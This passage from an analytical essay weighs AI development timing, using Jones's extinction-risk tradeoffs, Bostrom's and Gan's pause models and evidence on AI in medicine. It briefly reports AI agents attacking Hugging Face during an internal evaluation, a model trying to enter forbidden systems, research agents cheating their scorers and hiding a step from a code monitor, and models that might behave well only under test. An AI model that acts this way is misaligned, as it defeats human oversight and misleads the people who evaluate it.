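| Recognising false missile warnings | Specialised software | Realistic tests, and officers who can overrule it |
| Saving energy in buildings, transport and industry | Existing applications | Owners who install and maintain them |
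| Forecasting events in the coming months | Existing general models with access to news | Officials who act on the forecasts |
| Faster vaccine production and software repair | Mostly existing models | Factories, trials and maintainers |
| New sources of cheap clean energy | Possibly more capable models | Years of construction |
| Ending almost all other existential risk | Superintelligence, if AI can do it at all | Wide consent, or the power to do without it |

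Seven of the ten most successful bot makers in Metaculus's forecasting tournament were hobbyists using general models that others had trained. A halt that left existing models in use would not take these bots away, though their forecasts would probably improve more slowly. It would also do little to prevent AI persuasion, because existing models are already persuasive enough to beat experts.

The remedy in the last row matters most to the case for speed, because Binder assumes that a successful superintelligence would end all other existential risks. There is no experimental evidence for or against that assumption. Such a system might have to do something dangerous to end the risk of war. An AI that could find every submarine and stop every missile would protect the country that controlled it, but other nuclear powers would no longer be able to deter an attack, and they might strike before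 the system was ready.

Existing AI can also change how long it makes sense to wait. In the main example of Binder's rule, the best wait was about 21 years. If governments used existing tools to halve the background risk of 0.1% a year, the best wait would rise to about 24 years. If military AI doubled that risk instead, the best wait would fall to about 18 years.

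## How large the benefits are and how much risk they could justify

People hope that AI will make them richer and healthier and protect them from other catastrophes. Economists can weigh such gains against a risk of death, as governments already do when they decide how much to spend on safer roads or cleaner air. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applies the same methods to the risk of extinction. He finds that greater wealth alone usually justifies only a small risk, while longer lives could justify a much larger one.

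### When to switch the AI off

Jones imagines an AI that people can switch on and off. Each year it runs, it raises everyone's consumption at a rate g and has a chance δ of killing everyone. People choose T, the number of years to run it. In the working paper behind the article, Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), they choose T to maximise

e^(−δT) × u(c0 × e^(gT))

Here e^(−δT) is the chance of surviving T years, c0 is consumption today, and u is the well-being, or utility, that people get from a given level of consumption.

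Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Running the AI for one more year gains g, and it costs δ × v, the chance of extinction multiplied by what extinction would destroy. People should therefore keep the AI running until

v = g/δ

The length of the future doesn't affect the tradeoff between growth and extinction risk, because extinction would take away all later years and extra growth would improve them all. As people get richer, the value of a year of life rises, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, so another year of growth eventually stops being worth the risk.

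US regulators value the life of a 40-year-old at around $10 million. If that person has 40 years left, each year is worth about $250,000. Average consumption is $40,000 a year, so v, the ratio of the two, is about 6 in the United States today. Jones supposes that AI would raise growth to 10% a year, five times the average American rate of the past 150 years.

If consumption grows 10% a year and the risk of extinction is 1% a year, g/δ is 10, and people should run the AI until v has risen from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Jones begins with logarithmic utility, in which every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. The value of a year of life is then 6 + ln(c), where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. It reaches 10 when c is e^4, or about 55. This takes 40 years, and the chance that humanity dies out in that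 time is 1 − e^(−0.4), about one in three. For comparison, American income per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870.

If the risk is 2% a year, g/δ is only 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so people should switch the AI off at once. The result changes abruptly between these two cases. At a risk of 1.5% a year, the rule allows about 6.7 years of AI and a total extinction risk of about 10%, and above 1.67% it allows none. Jones made up the yearly rates in both cases to illustrate the model, and nobody can estimate the real one to within a factor of two, so the model can't be used to decide whether to run the AI, even if its assumptions about well-being are right.

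### Why wealth alone justifies little risk

Logarithmic utility has no upper limit, so enough money can make up for almost any danger. Many economists think that extra consumption loses its value faster than this. Jones represents their view with

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

As in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a larger γ means that extra consumption loses value faster as people get richer. When γ is above 1, well-being can never exceed ū, however rich people become. With γ at 2 and a yearly extinction risk of 1%, people should run the AI for only 4.5 years, which would make them 57% richer at a total extinction risk of 4%.

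Jones then builds a fuller model in which people either adopt AI permanently or never adopt it. Adoption carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and each person has a 1% chance of dying each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. The model discounts future well-being by 1% a year, after allowing for births. The table gives the highest extinction risk at which adoption would still be worthwhile.

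| γ | 10% growth, same death rate | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, same death rate | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

The 4.9% is easy to reproduce. With γ at 2, ū is 7, and for a yearly death rate m the total value of the future is

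7/(0.01 + m) − 1/(0.01 + m + g)

Without AI, the total is 350 − 25 = 325. With 10% growth, it is 350 − 8.3, or about 341.7. AI makes the future only about 5% better, so a 4.9% chance of losing that future cancels the gain. Even infinite consumption would raise the total only to 350. If γ were 1 or below, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and takes it as a reason to prefer values of γ above 1.

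If γ is 1.5, the value Trammell and Aschenbrenner used in their simulation, Jones's formula gives a risk limit of about 10% for faster growth with no change in death rates. The limit also depends on how rich people already are. With γ at 2, the average American would accept a risk of 4.9%, someone who consumes half as much would accept 10%, and someone who consumes twice as much would accept only 2.4%. Most people in the world are much poorer than Americans, so a limit based on American incomes understates the risk they would accept for faster growth.

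A growth rate of 10% is also a generous assumption, although the researcher Tom Davidson tentatively gave a 30% chance that growth would exceed 30% a year for at least a decade before 2100 (cited in Tom Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, 2024). The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add only about 1% to US output in total over ten years. If AI raised growth from 2% to 3% a year, the limit at a γ of 2 would fall from 4.9% to 1.5%. If it added a tenth of a percentage point a year, which is roughly Acemoglu's figure, the limit would be about 0.2%, even if the extra growth lasted forever.

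Acemoglu estimated the effects of tools that help people with some of their tasks. Such tools are much less likely than a superintelligence to wipe out humanity, so comparing the benefits he estimated with a superintelligence's risks would be misleading. Jones makes the same point about the optimistic case, writing that the kind of AI most likely to transform living standards is also the most likely to be dangerous.

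### Lives saved and lives risked

Halving the death rate changes Jones's results far more than infinite wealth does. With γ at 2 and growth of 10%, halving the death rate raises the tolerable extinction risk from 4.9% to 29%. Jones explains that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units", because each changes a person's chance of being alive. As people get richer, another car or holiday becomes less valuable to them, but longer life does not.

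Most of the 29% comes from longer life. With a 1% death rate and a 1% discount rate, a constant stream of well-being is worth 50 years of it. If the death rate falls to 0.5%, the same stream is worth about 67 years. A 25% risk of losing it all would reduce that expected value to about 50 years, so longer life alone justifies a risk of about 25%, whatever happens to incomes. Faster growth adds the other four percentage points.

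This is a milder version of the result from Bostrom's life-expectancy model, in which a successful launch multiplies remaining life by 35. In Jones's model, AI only doubles remaining life, and he discounts later years.

Jones's model, like Bostrom's, treats the certain death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance that everyone dies, which raises the limit. He accepts that people who think extinction is worse might set lower limits. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) gives an economic reason to distinguish the two outcomes: people who care about their children can partly make up for their own mortality by having a family, but no family would survive extinction. The two are therefore equivalent only for someone who cares about nothing beyond their own survival.

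Jones's model also favours the gamble by comparing it with a world that never adopts AI. In that world the death rate stays at 1% forever, although medicine has been lowering death rates for generations. If ordinary research would have halved the rate in 50 years anyway, the limit on acceptable risk would fall from 29% to about 20%. A society that rejects a 29% risk this year could also still adopt AI later. Jones notes that it may be best to wait while safety research is lowering the risk, and that his limits apply once the risk cannot be reduced further.

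### What happens when the future counts for more

As one would expect, people in Jones's model accept less extinction risk the more they care about the distant future, if AI only makes them richer. With γ at 2, an AI that brings infinite consumption justifies an extinction risk of up to 7.1% in the main case. When Jones lowers the discount rate, after allowing for births, from 1% to −0.45%, the limit falls to 3.1%. The rate can be negative because births outweigh the discounting. As the discounting itself disappears, the limit falls to zero.

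If the same AI also halves the death rate, a lower discount rate raises the limit from 30% to 91%. At that discount rate and a death rate of 1%, the combined yearly rate is 0.55%, so a constant stream is worth about 182 years. Halving the death rate lowers the combined rate to 0.05%, which makes the stream worth 2,000 years. The limit is 91% because a 9% chance of 2,000 years is worth about as much as 182 years for certain.

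That increase comes largely from population growth. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so when fewer people die, the population grows half a percentage point faster every year, forever. He replies that rapid population growth is not essential. In his example, the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles their lifespans, so the population doubles and then stays level. But in that case, a planner who adds up everyone's well-being would accept a risk of up to 50%, far below 91%.

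Even the 50% depends on treating a world with twice as many people as twice as good. Houlden shows that, in the simpler model, if running AI makes the population grow by 1% a year, that growth completely offsets a 1% yearly risk of extinction, so there is never a reason to switch the AI off. Someone who thinks extinction would be a loss beyond the number of lives it ended has no reason to accept that exchange. Low discounting therefore supports a large gamble only when combined with the view that adding people makes the world proportionally better.

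### Growth without AI, and the option to pause

In the simple model, consumption grows only while the AI is running, which also makes AI look attractive. Houlden lets it grow by 2% a year at other times. Running the AI then adds eight percentage points of growth instead of ten, and extinction would destroy a future that was going to improve even without the AI. In the almost logarithmic case, with a 1% yearly risk, the best running time drops from 37 years to 15. The effect is smaller when extra consumption loses its value faster, because the best running time was already short.

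Houlden also uses the model to judge a six-month pause. He assumes that AI would bring 30% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and that research during the pause would lower that risk by a twentieth or a tenth. The pause's effect on the value of the future ranges from a loss of about 0.4% to a gain of about 3.3%. It helps only when extra consumption keeps much of its value and either people discount the future lightly or the research achieves the larger reduction. But every version leaves out medical benefits and assumes that the pause postpones extremely fast growth.

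He then let people choose how long to pause, with the yearly risk falling by 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. In his original results, the best choice in most cases was not to pause. In August 2025 he reported that his code had found local optima, choices that were better than similar ones but not the best overall. This error is easy to make with pauses because a short pause may be worse than none while a longer one is better than either. The corrected results include pauses that were missing from the original table. His original conclusion that a pause requires both fast safety progress and either slowly diminishing returns or a low discount rate is therefore unreliable.

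### What safety is worth in money

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will build advanced AI and asks how much people should pay to make it safer. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the United States produces per person in a year. He compares this with the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of people.

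In Jones's main example, AI carries a 1% risk of extinction, which arrives after ten years. Spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of that risk, and no amount of spending could remove more than half. He calculates that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year on reducing the risk, even if future generations count for nothing. Across ten million simulations with different assumptions, the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. In about a third of them it was zero, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it.

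These percentages are hard to reconcile with the values Jones assigns to lives. In the March 2025 draft, he values removing a 1% risk at about 1.2 years of GDP, after allowing for the ten-year wait. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of GDP, but in his example it lowers the risk only from 1% to 0.67%, a reduction worth about 0.4 years of GDP. The formula appears to count the value of life in years of consumption but the spending in ten-year periods.

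A more modest version of his claim avoids this problem. Spending 1% of GDP for ten years costs a tenth of a year's GDP, so at Jones's values it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.08 percentage points. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, puts 1% of US GDP at more than $310 billion a year, about 3,000 times Ord's estimate of what the whole world spent specifically on existential risk in 2020. Nobody has measured how much this spending could reduce the risk, but if the risk from AI is several per cent, the reduction needed is a small fraction of it.

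Jones suggests taxing the specialised chips used to train AI and spending the money on safety research. This would fund the research without requiring a halt to AI development, though a heavy tax would slow development somewhat.

### How soon AI could lower death rates

For the high limits in his table, Jones assumes that the death rate halves on the day people adopt AI. The next table uses his formula with γ at 2 and growth of 10%, but varies how far and how soon the death rate falls. If it doesn't fall, the limit is 4.9%.

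| Fall in the yearly death rate | At once | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 9.7% | 8.9% | 8.2% |
| One fifth | 14.6% | 13.0% | 11.6% |
| One half | 29.0% | 25.6% | 22.6% |

How far the death rate falls matters more than a wait of ten or twenty years, because the model also includes the benefit to people who live later. For someone old or ill now, the timing could matter more than anything else. The evidence so far covers particular drugs and tests, none of which comes close to halving the death rate.

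One of the best results for an AI-designed drug comes from a trial of rentosertib, which treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a usually fatal scarring of the lungs. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein that the drug blocks and to design the molecule. In 2025 Xu, Ren and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* that over 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose gained about 98 millilitres of lung capacity on average, while those on a placebo lost about 20. But the trial had only 71 patients, about 18 in each group, and mainly tested safety. Only a larger and longer trial could show whether the drug keeps people alive.

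Other results are less encouraging. In May 2025 Recursion dropped REC-994, a treatment for a disease of blood vessels in the brain, after longer follow-up failed to confirm early signs that it worked. The company had found the drug by using AI to analyse images of cells. A 2024 review by Jayatunga and colleagues found that AI-discovered drugs passed early safety trials 80% to 90% of the time, well above the usual rate. About 40% succeeded in the next stage, which tests whether a drug works. That is similar to the rate for other drugs, though few AI-discovered drugs had got that far. AI may therefore be better at designing safe molecules than at choosing which biological process to target.

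Screening can benefit patients sooner, because hospitals can add software to a service they already run. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening in which AI decided which scans needed two readers. In results published in 2025, screening with AI detected 29% more cancers and left radiologists with 44% fewer scans to read. The final results, published in *The Lancet* in 2026, covered cancers that appeared between screenings, which are often the dangerous ones. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. That difference could be due to chance, so the trial established only that AI was no worse on this measure. It did not measure whether fewer women died.

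Human trials and approval of a new drug usually take six to ten years, and only about one in ten drugs that enter trials wins approval. If researchers took five years to design a drug and eight to test it, an AI that designed drugs instantly would cut the total from 13 years to eight. If AI instead raised the success rate from one in ten to one in five, the same number of trials would produce twice as many new drugs, though none would arrive sooner. Doctors must also wait to see whether a treatment for ageing prevents deaths, and faster computers cannot shorten that wait much. A superintelligence might predict trial results well enough for regulators to need fewer trials, but no existing system can do this.

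A dispute in September 2026 concerned the stage before drug design, when biologists discover something that might be useful. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that Claude had discovered the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that 950 AI agents spent 21 hours searching a DNA database. They picked out 3,500 enzymes of a kind that copies RNA into DNA, and narrowed these to 20. One agent then noticed an unusual repeating pattern beside the gene for one of them. Anthropic said a similar analysis could take an experienced scientist weeks or months.

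Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said that his unpublished research described the same system. His team had worked on it for about four years and shared that work with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). It is unclear whether those conversations influenced the result, but if they did, the 21-hour figure would make AI look much faster at working alone than it is.

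The quarrel over credit matters less for patients than the work that remains. Nobody yet knows what the enzyme system does, and Anthropic has not published the work in a peer-reviewed journal. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, called the results interesting but preliminary and noted that they do not demonstrate gene editing. Biologists first described CRISPR's repeats in 1987 and turned the system into an editing tool in 2012, and regulators approved the first treatment in late 2023. A faster search for unusual DNA would have shortened only part of that process.

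Almost five million children under five die every year, many of them from diseases that existing vaccines and medicines can prevent or cure. AI could help health workers diagnose these children and deliver supplies, but clinics also need staff, money and roads. Better use of existing AI might save more lives in the next few years than a more capable model would.

### A break-even sum for one year's delay

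A rough calculation, which leaves out much of what Jones includes, shows how much a year's delay would have to reduce extinction risk to be justified. Extinction would kill all 8.2 billion people alive, so each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 82 million expected deaths. About 62 million people already die each year.

If AI could prevent every death, delaying it by a year would result in 62 million preventable deaths. In expectation, the delay would save more lives than it would lose if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.76 percentage points, which is 62 million divided by a world population of 8.2 billion. If AI could prevent a fifth of deaths, the delay would result in about 12 million preventable deaths, and the required reduction would be about 0.15 points. Preventing even a fifth of deaths is ambitious, since all cancers together kill about 10 million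 people a year.

Even if clinical trials are slow, delaying AI by a year could push back each later medical advance by a year. If AI would eventually prevent a fifth of deaths, a delay that did this would lead to extra deaths equal to a fifth of one year's total, whether the cures would have arrived in two years or fifteen. The delay would cause fewer extra deaths if other researchers or existing AI found the same cures in the meantime.

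Jones's fuller model gives a similar range. With γ at 2, postponing a nearly safe AI by a year lowers the value of the future by about 0.2% if AI brings only faster growth, and by about 0.6% if it also halves the death rate. To be worthwhile, the delay would have to cut extinction risk by about 0.2 percentage points in the first case and 0.6 in the second. These figures include lost income, and show again that most of the loss from waiting comes from deaths.

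Whether a delay reduces risk enough depends on both the starting risk and the speed of research. If a launch would carry a 10% risk and a year's research cuts that risk by a fifth, the reduction is two percentage points, well above the higher threshold of 0.76. If the research cuts it by only a hundredth, the reduction is 0.1 points, which is below even the lower threshold of 0.15.

The sum counts every death equally, although most people who die in a given year are old and extinction would also kill the young. Suppose AI gave each person it saved another ten years, while extinction took 40 from the average person. Counting years instead of lives would then divide the required reductions by four, to about 0.19 and 0.04 points. But if AI could keep people healthy for centuries, an 80-year-old who died during the delay would lose nearly as many years as a child, and the original figures would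 be more accurate.

The calculation also leaves out future generations. If their loss were counted, a much smaller reduction in extinction risk would justify a delay. Other existential dangers raise the required reduction. If they carry a 0.1% risk each year and AI would end them, a year's delay adds about 0.1 percentage points, raising the requirement from 0.15 to 0.25. A delay might also prevent deaths from AI-assisted attacks or accidents that humanity would survive, and counting those lives would lower the requirement.

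## Whether extra time makes AI safer

In the timing models described so far, safety research removes the same fraction of the remaining risk from AI every year, regardless of which AI systems are available to study. Real progress is unlikely to be so steady. If it comes in bursts, the timing of a delay could matter as much as its length.

### Why a late pause might achieve more

Bostrom also has a multiphase model that divides the time before launch into two periods. In the first, nobody can yet build AGI, so safety researchers study weaker systems and must guess which of their methods will carry over to AGI. The second begins when a capable enough system exists and lasts until its developers deploy it widely. During this period, researchers can examine the system itself, raise its abilities gradually while they look for faults, and use it to help with their work. Bostrom expects a burst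 of progress at first, which he calls a "safety windfall", and then slower gains as researchers run out of easier problems.

In one of his scenarios, the system already exists and safety work goes through four stages. The table applies his assumed rates to an initial launch risk of 50%.

| Stage | Length | Yearly fall in risk | Launch risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very fast progress | 3.6 months | 70% | 35% |
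| Fast progress | 1 year | 25% | 26% |
| Slow progress | 5 years | 5% | 20% |
| Very slow progress | no limit | 2% | 10% after another 35 years |

About half of the improvement in the first 6.3 years comes in the first 3.6 months. The best pause in this scenario lasts 1.3 years and ends exactly when progress drops from 25% to 5% a year. After that, another year of research reduces the risk too little to make up for the people who die in the meantime. The best pause is 3.6 months if the risk starts at 5% and 6.3 years if it starts at 80%.

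In the 50% case, people would launch a system that still had about a one in four chance of killing everyone. This is because Bostrom counts only the interests of people now alive. Under Binder's rule, which considers only humanity's survival, the same slow progress would justify a far longer wait, about 78 years if the background risk is 0.1% a year.

The multiphase model can also favour hurrying towards AGI. Suppose AGI is five years away, the risk starts at 50%, and research lowers it by 5% a year until then. After those five years and a pause of 1.3 years, the risk at launch would be about 20%. If developers could build the system immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, the risk would be about 26%, but the launch would come five years sooner, which makes the faster path better in the model. If early research lowers the risk by 10% a year instead, it is still best to hurry, but then to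 pause for about four years. The launch would come only 11 months earlier than if nobody had hurried or paused, but researchers would spend nearly all of the time before it studying the finished system.

The case for hurrying depends heavily on the model's death rate of 2.5% a year, which overstates how many people die during a short delay. At that rate, an average person in the first example has a 72% chance of living to see a successful launch on the faster path and a 68% chance on the slower one. At the actual rate of about 0.76%, the slower path gives the better chance, 76% against 73%. Someone impatient for a better life might still choose the faster path.

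Bostrom also assumes that developers can skip the early years without losing the later burst, or even part of it. If researchers need those years to build the tools for studying a powerful system, hurrying would make the burst smaller. The case for a short pause once the system exists is stronger because it assumes only that researchers learn more from the real system than from its predecessors. Amodei relies on the same point when he argues for slowing down now rather than in 2023.

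The best pause also depends on how dangerous the world is during it. If the death rate doubled when AGI became possible, the best pause in the 80% case would shrink from 6.3 years to 2.6. If the death rate fell to the level that a successful launch would bring, the best pause would grow to 18 years. Bostrom thinks a higher death rate is more likely, because people could misuse nearly finished systems immediately, while new medicines would still need trials.

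### Letting test results set the date

A fixed pause lasts equally long whether a system is safe or dangerous. Bostrom therefore adds a version in which developers do not know how dangerous their system is and use tests to find out. The system's initial chance of causing a catastrophe is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Safety work then lowers the risk in stages, as before, and developers run a new test each time it removes another fifth of the remaining risk. A system with risk r fails a test with probability r.

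The seven possible risks average 50% at first. In the scenario above, the first test comes after about two months, when safety work has lowered the average to 40%. If the system passes, the developers' estimate of the risk drops to about 24%, because safer systems pass more often. If it fails, the estimate rises to about 64%. The second test comes about seven months after the system first exists. Two passes bring the estimate down to about 13%. Two failures leave it at about 56%, which is still above the initial 50% even though the system has become safer.

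Developers therefore need a policy for responding to test results rather than a fixed launch date. In Bostrom's calculations, the best policy usually leads to a launch within a year or two if the system passes and a longer wait if it keeps failing. He notes that the tests mostly separate terrible systems from those that are not obviously terrible. They could not reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk, and many people would disagree about whether to launch at roughly those levels.

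This version assumes that dangerous systems tend to fail the tests. If every dangerous system could recognise a test and behave well, as Yudkowsky and his colleagues feared, all systems would pass and the estimate after the first test would stay at 40%. Repeated tests would also add less than the model implies if they all missed the same fault, since the model assumes that each result is independent evidence. Bostrom stresses that testing has value only if the people in charge are willing to delay a launch when results are bad.

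### How much research a safety promise requires

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, starts from the problem that a government has to write its rules before it knows how productive safety research is. He models the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. The catastrophe in his model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. The monthly hazard is

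[h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

where F is the capability of the best model and dF/dt is the speed at which it improves. The function h(F) gives the danger of running a model of that capability for a month, and k(F) gives the danger of each advance to a stronger one. S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding about 0.69 to S halves both dangers, for the current model and all later ones.

Suppose a government promises to keep the hazard below a monthly ceiling, and also promises that no stage of AI development will arrive more than 12 months late, so that a foreign rival cannot take the lead. At full speed the whole period would last 18 months, so it can last at most 30. Gan works out in four steps whether both promises are possible:

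1. Without any safety knowledge, running the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month. At that rate, catastrophe would arrive after 11 days on average. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month, or about a 4.8% chance each month, so the hazard has to fall by a factor of 57.
2. Halving it five times would reduce it by a factor of 32, and six times by a factor of 64. The required factor of 57 takes about 5.8 halvings.
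3. If companies put all their computing power into safety research, each halving would take slightly more than 2.9 months. The 5.8 halvings would therefore take at least 17.2 months.
4. That fits into 30 months, but research must be at least 17.2/30, or 57%, as productive as Gan supposes. Below that level, no policy can keep both promises.

Adding researchers or chips does not shorten the 17.2 months much, because extra computing power brings diminishing returns. Companies in the scenario normally use 5% of their computing power for safety. Using 20 times as much makes learning only 2.7 times as fast.

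The 17.2 months also leave no computing power for developing the final model. Gan therefore looks for a policy that companies could follow, and proposes that they do only safety research for up to a year before developing AI. Computing power doubles every six months in the scenario, so after a year they would have four times as much. They could then develop AI at the original speed with an eighth of their computing power instead of half, and use some or all of the rest for safety. The table compares versions of this policy with developing AI at full speed.

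| Policy | Productivity of safety research | Chance of catastrophe | Services lost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | As supposed | 75% | none |
| A year of learning, then all spare computing power for safety | 69% of that | 8% | 13% |
| The same | As supposed | 2% | 13% |
| 7.5 months of learning, then 40% of computing power for safety | As supposed | 8% | 4.1% |

Customers would get no AI services for 30 months. The loss over five years is only 13% because services return at full strength afterwards, when computing power is much greater. A company without customers for two and a half years would also struggle to pay for the chips that the policy depends on. Gan's model leaves this out, because it assumes that computing power grows at the same rate whatever happens. The policy in the last row, with its smaller loss, is more realistic, but it keeps the promise only if research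 is as productive as Gan supposes.

The main inputs are all judgments by the AI Futures Project, not measurements. The group supplied the 18 months, the 75% risk and the year that a rival would need to catch up. It also guessed that strict limits on risk would lower the 75% to about 40%. Gan treats those limits as a 12-month pause and calculates that, for the pause to have that effect, a month of ordinary research effort must remove 8.3% of all later danger.

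The model therefore can't show that extra time makes AI safer, because its main estimate of how fast safety improves comes from a guess that it does improve with time. The 8% and 75% figures would follow if that guess were right. The calculation is more useful in reverse, to find out how productive research would have to be before a government could honestly make both promises.

If research were less productive than assumed, the effect would depend on the kind of rule. At half the assumed productivity, a company that slowed down just enough to stay under the ceiling would finish some stages 25 months late, and at a quarter, 52 months late. Under a rule that fixes the shares of computing power, the stages would finish on schedule, but the danger would be greater. Gan finds that if safety research achieved nothing, such a rule would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points compared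 with full speed, because people would spend longer with dangerous models.

### Whether to learn early or late

In the main version of Gan's scenario, the best time for a 12-month pause is the very beginning. If companies moved their capability research into safety for that year, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 15%. Knowledge gained early makes every later model safer, and the first model is the least dangerous one to keep running while researchers work. After about month 16.7 of the 18, even a short pause of this kind would raise the risk, because the existing model would already be very dangerous and little development would remain to benefit from new knowledge.

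This looks like the opposite of Bostrom's advice, so Gan tests which assumptions would reverse the result. Making research three times as productive by the end of the period leaves the best date for a pause unchanged. If half of all safety knowledge becomes useless as models advance, the best date moves only to month 2.1. With both changes, it moves to month 9.2, and the later pause leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe instead of 30%. A late pause is better only when researchers learn much more from stronger models and much of what they learned earlier no longer applies.

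The two models differ most in their assumptions about unreleased systems. Bostrom assumes that a finished system is harmless until its developers launch it, while Gan assumes that a system can escape control whenever it is running, including inside the company. The attack on Hugging Face supports Gan's assumption, since OpenAI's agents carried it out during an internal evaluation.

The advice conflicts less than it seems to. Gan's period begins with an AI that can do all of a software engineer's work, so researchers who paused at that point would have a very capable system to study. Waiting for a better one would be risky, because in his scenario about three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months if development runs at full speed. Officials who planned to stop just before the end could easily stop too late.

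### What experiments show about safety research

Safety research might become more productive if AI systems did more of it. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026) reports an attempt to automate part of the work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten faults in language models, including deception, telling users what they want to hear, obeying disguised harmful requests, and meeting the letter of a goal while ignoring what the user wanted.

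For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, and tried it on a small open model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the result on three to five public tests and rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at general tasks. The agents could see one another's scores and build on the best ideas. The best-scoring methods also reduced all ten faults on tests the agents had never seen, and they also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

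Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the faults, giving each researcher up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents, because they could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while the researchers could not test or revise their ideas. But each agent cost only about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 for each researcher. Running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, plus the chips for training, while one researcher's eight hours cost $1,200.

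This is good evidence that AI can speed up some safety research. But Chen and colleagues chose the faults partly because public tests could already measure them, and many of the worst fears about superintelligence concern faults that nobody yet knows how to test for. The scores also cannot be used to estimate the number missing from Gan's model, because an AI that lies less often in a test may be no less likely to escape human control.

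The monitors also caught agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, a figure that leaves out any cheating the monitors missed. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Others wrote training data that imitated the tests, or hid a forbidden step from the program that reviewed their code. Chen and colleagues excluded these runs. Cheating would be more dangerous in research where people have no reliable test and must judge the result themselves.

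Faster safety research would make each month of delay more valuable. In the example where a two-year delay lowers the risk from 50% to 32%, automation that made safety research three times as fast would lower it to about 13%, because two years would produce as much research as six years at the original pace. But AI is also speeding up capability research. If both became three times as fast and nobody slowed down, companies would reach each dangerous stage with no more safety knowledge than before. Automation therefore helps most if companies apply it to safety while limiting its use in building stronger models.

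In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to enter forbidden systems and GPT-6 Astra never did. This suggests that a particular fault can become rarer from one model to the next, but it doesn't show how much of the change came from safety research or how much work it took.

Safety progress could also be lost. Developers look for bad intentions partly by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and they would lose this check if they could not follow a new model's reasoning. If half of all safety knowledge became useless over the period Gan models, his policy of learning first would require research to be more productive than he assumes. Researchers could measure such losses by applying the same fixes to successive models and testing each one on problems they had kept hidden. Better measurements could also reduce the services lost to safety. If a government could rule out any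 research productivity below Gan's assumed value, it could keep its promises while losing 4.1% of services instead of 13%.

### Faster progress after a pause

A common objection to pausing is that chips and algorithms would keep improving in the meantime. When the pause ended, companies could use this "overhang" of improvements all at once, and AI might advance more abruptly than if nobody had paused. Bostrom lists this risk among the ways a pause could backfire and adds that people would have had no chance to get used to the intermediate systems. In an extreme case, the pause would last until someone could build a superintelligence on an ordinary computer, where no government could control it.

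A year's pause could delay AI by much less than a year, because computing power would keep growing in the meantime. In Gan's scenario, a company that paused for a year at the start and then resumed its usual research would have four times the computing power. It would finish the remaining development in about 11 months instead of 18, so the pause would delay the final model by only 5.2 months. Better algorithms would add to this effect. If the computation needed for a given model also fell by a factor of three each year, as in the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, a company could do the equivalent of 12 times as much training after a year's pause.

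The overhang grows with the length of the pause. If computing power doubles every six months, it grows about 1.5-fold during a pause of 3.6 months, sixfold in 1.3 years, and a thousandfold in five years, though chip factories and power supplies probably could not keep up that pace. The objection is therefore weak against the brief pause that Bostrom favours and much stronger against a ban lasting decades. A pause might also slow the growth, since investors buy chips partly because they expect better models. But existing models would still earn money, and companies might keep buying chips to be ready when the pause ended.

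Faster progress after a pause can reduce the danger. Gan calculates that a one-year pause at the start would lower the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, even if researchers learned nothing from it. People would spend the extra year with a fairly safe model and then pass more quickly through the stages with dangerous ones. A pause that began after month 12.8 would raise the risk, because people would spend the year with a model that was already dangerous.

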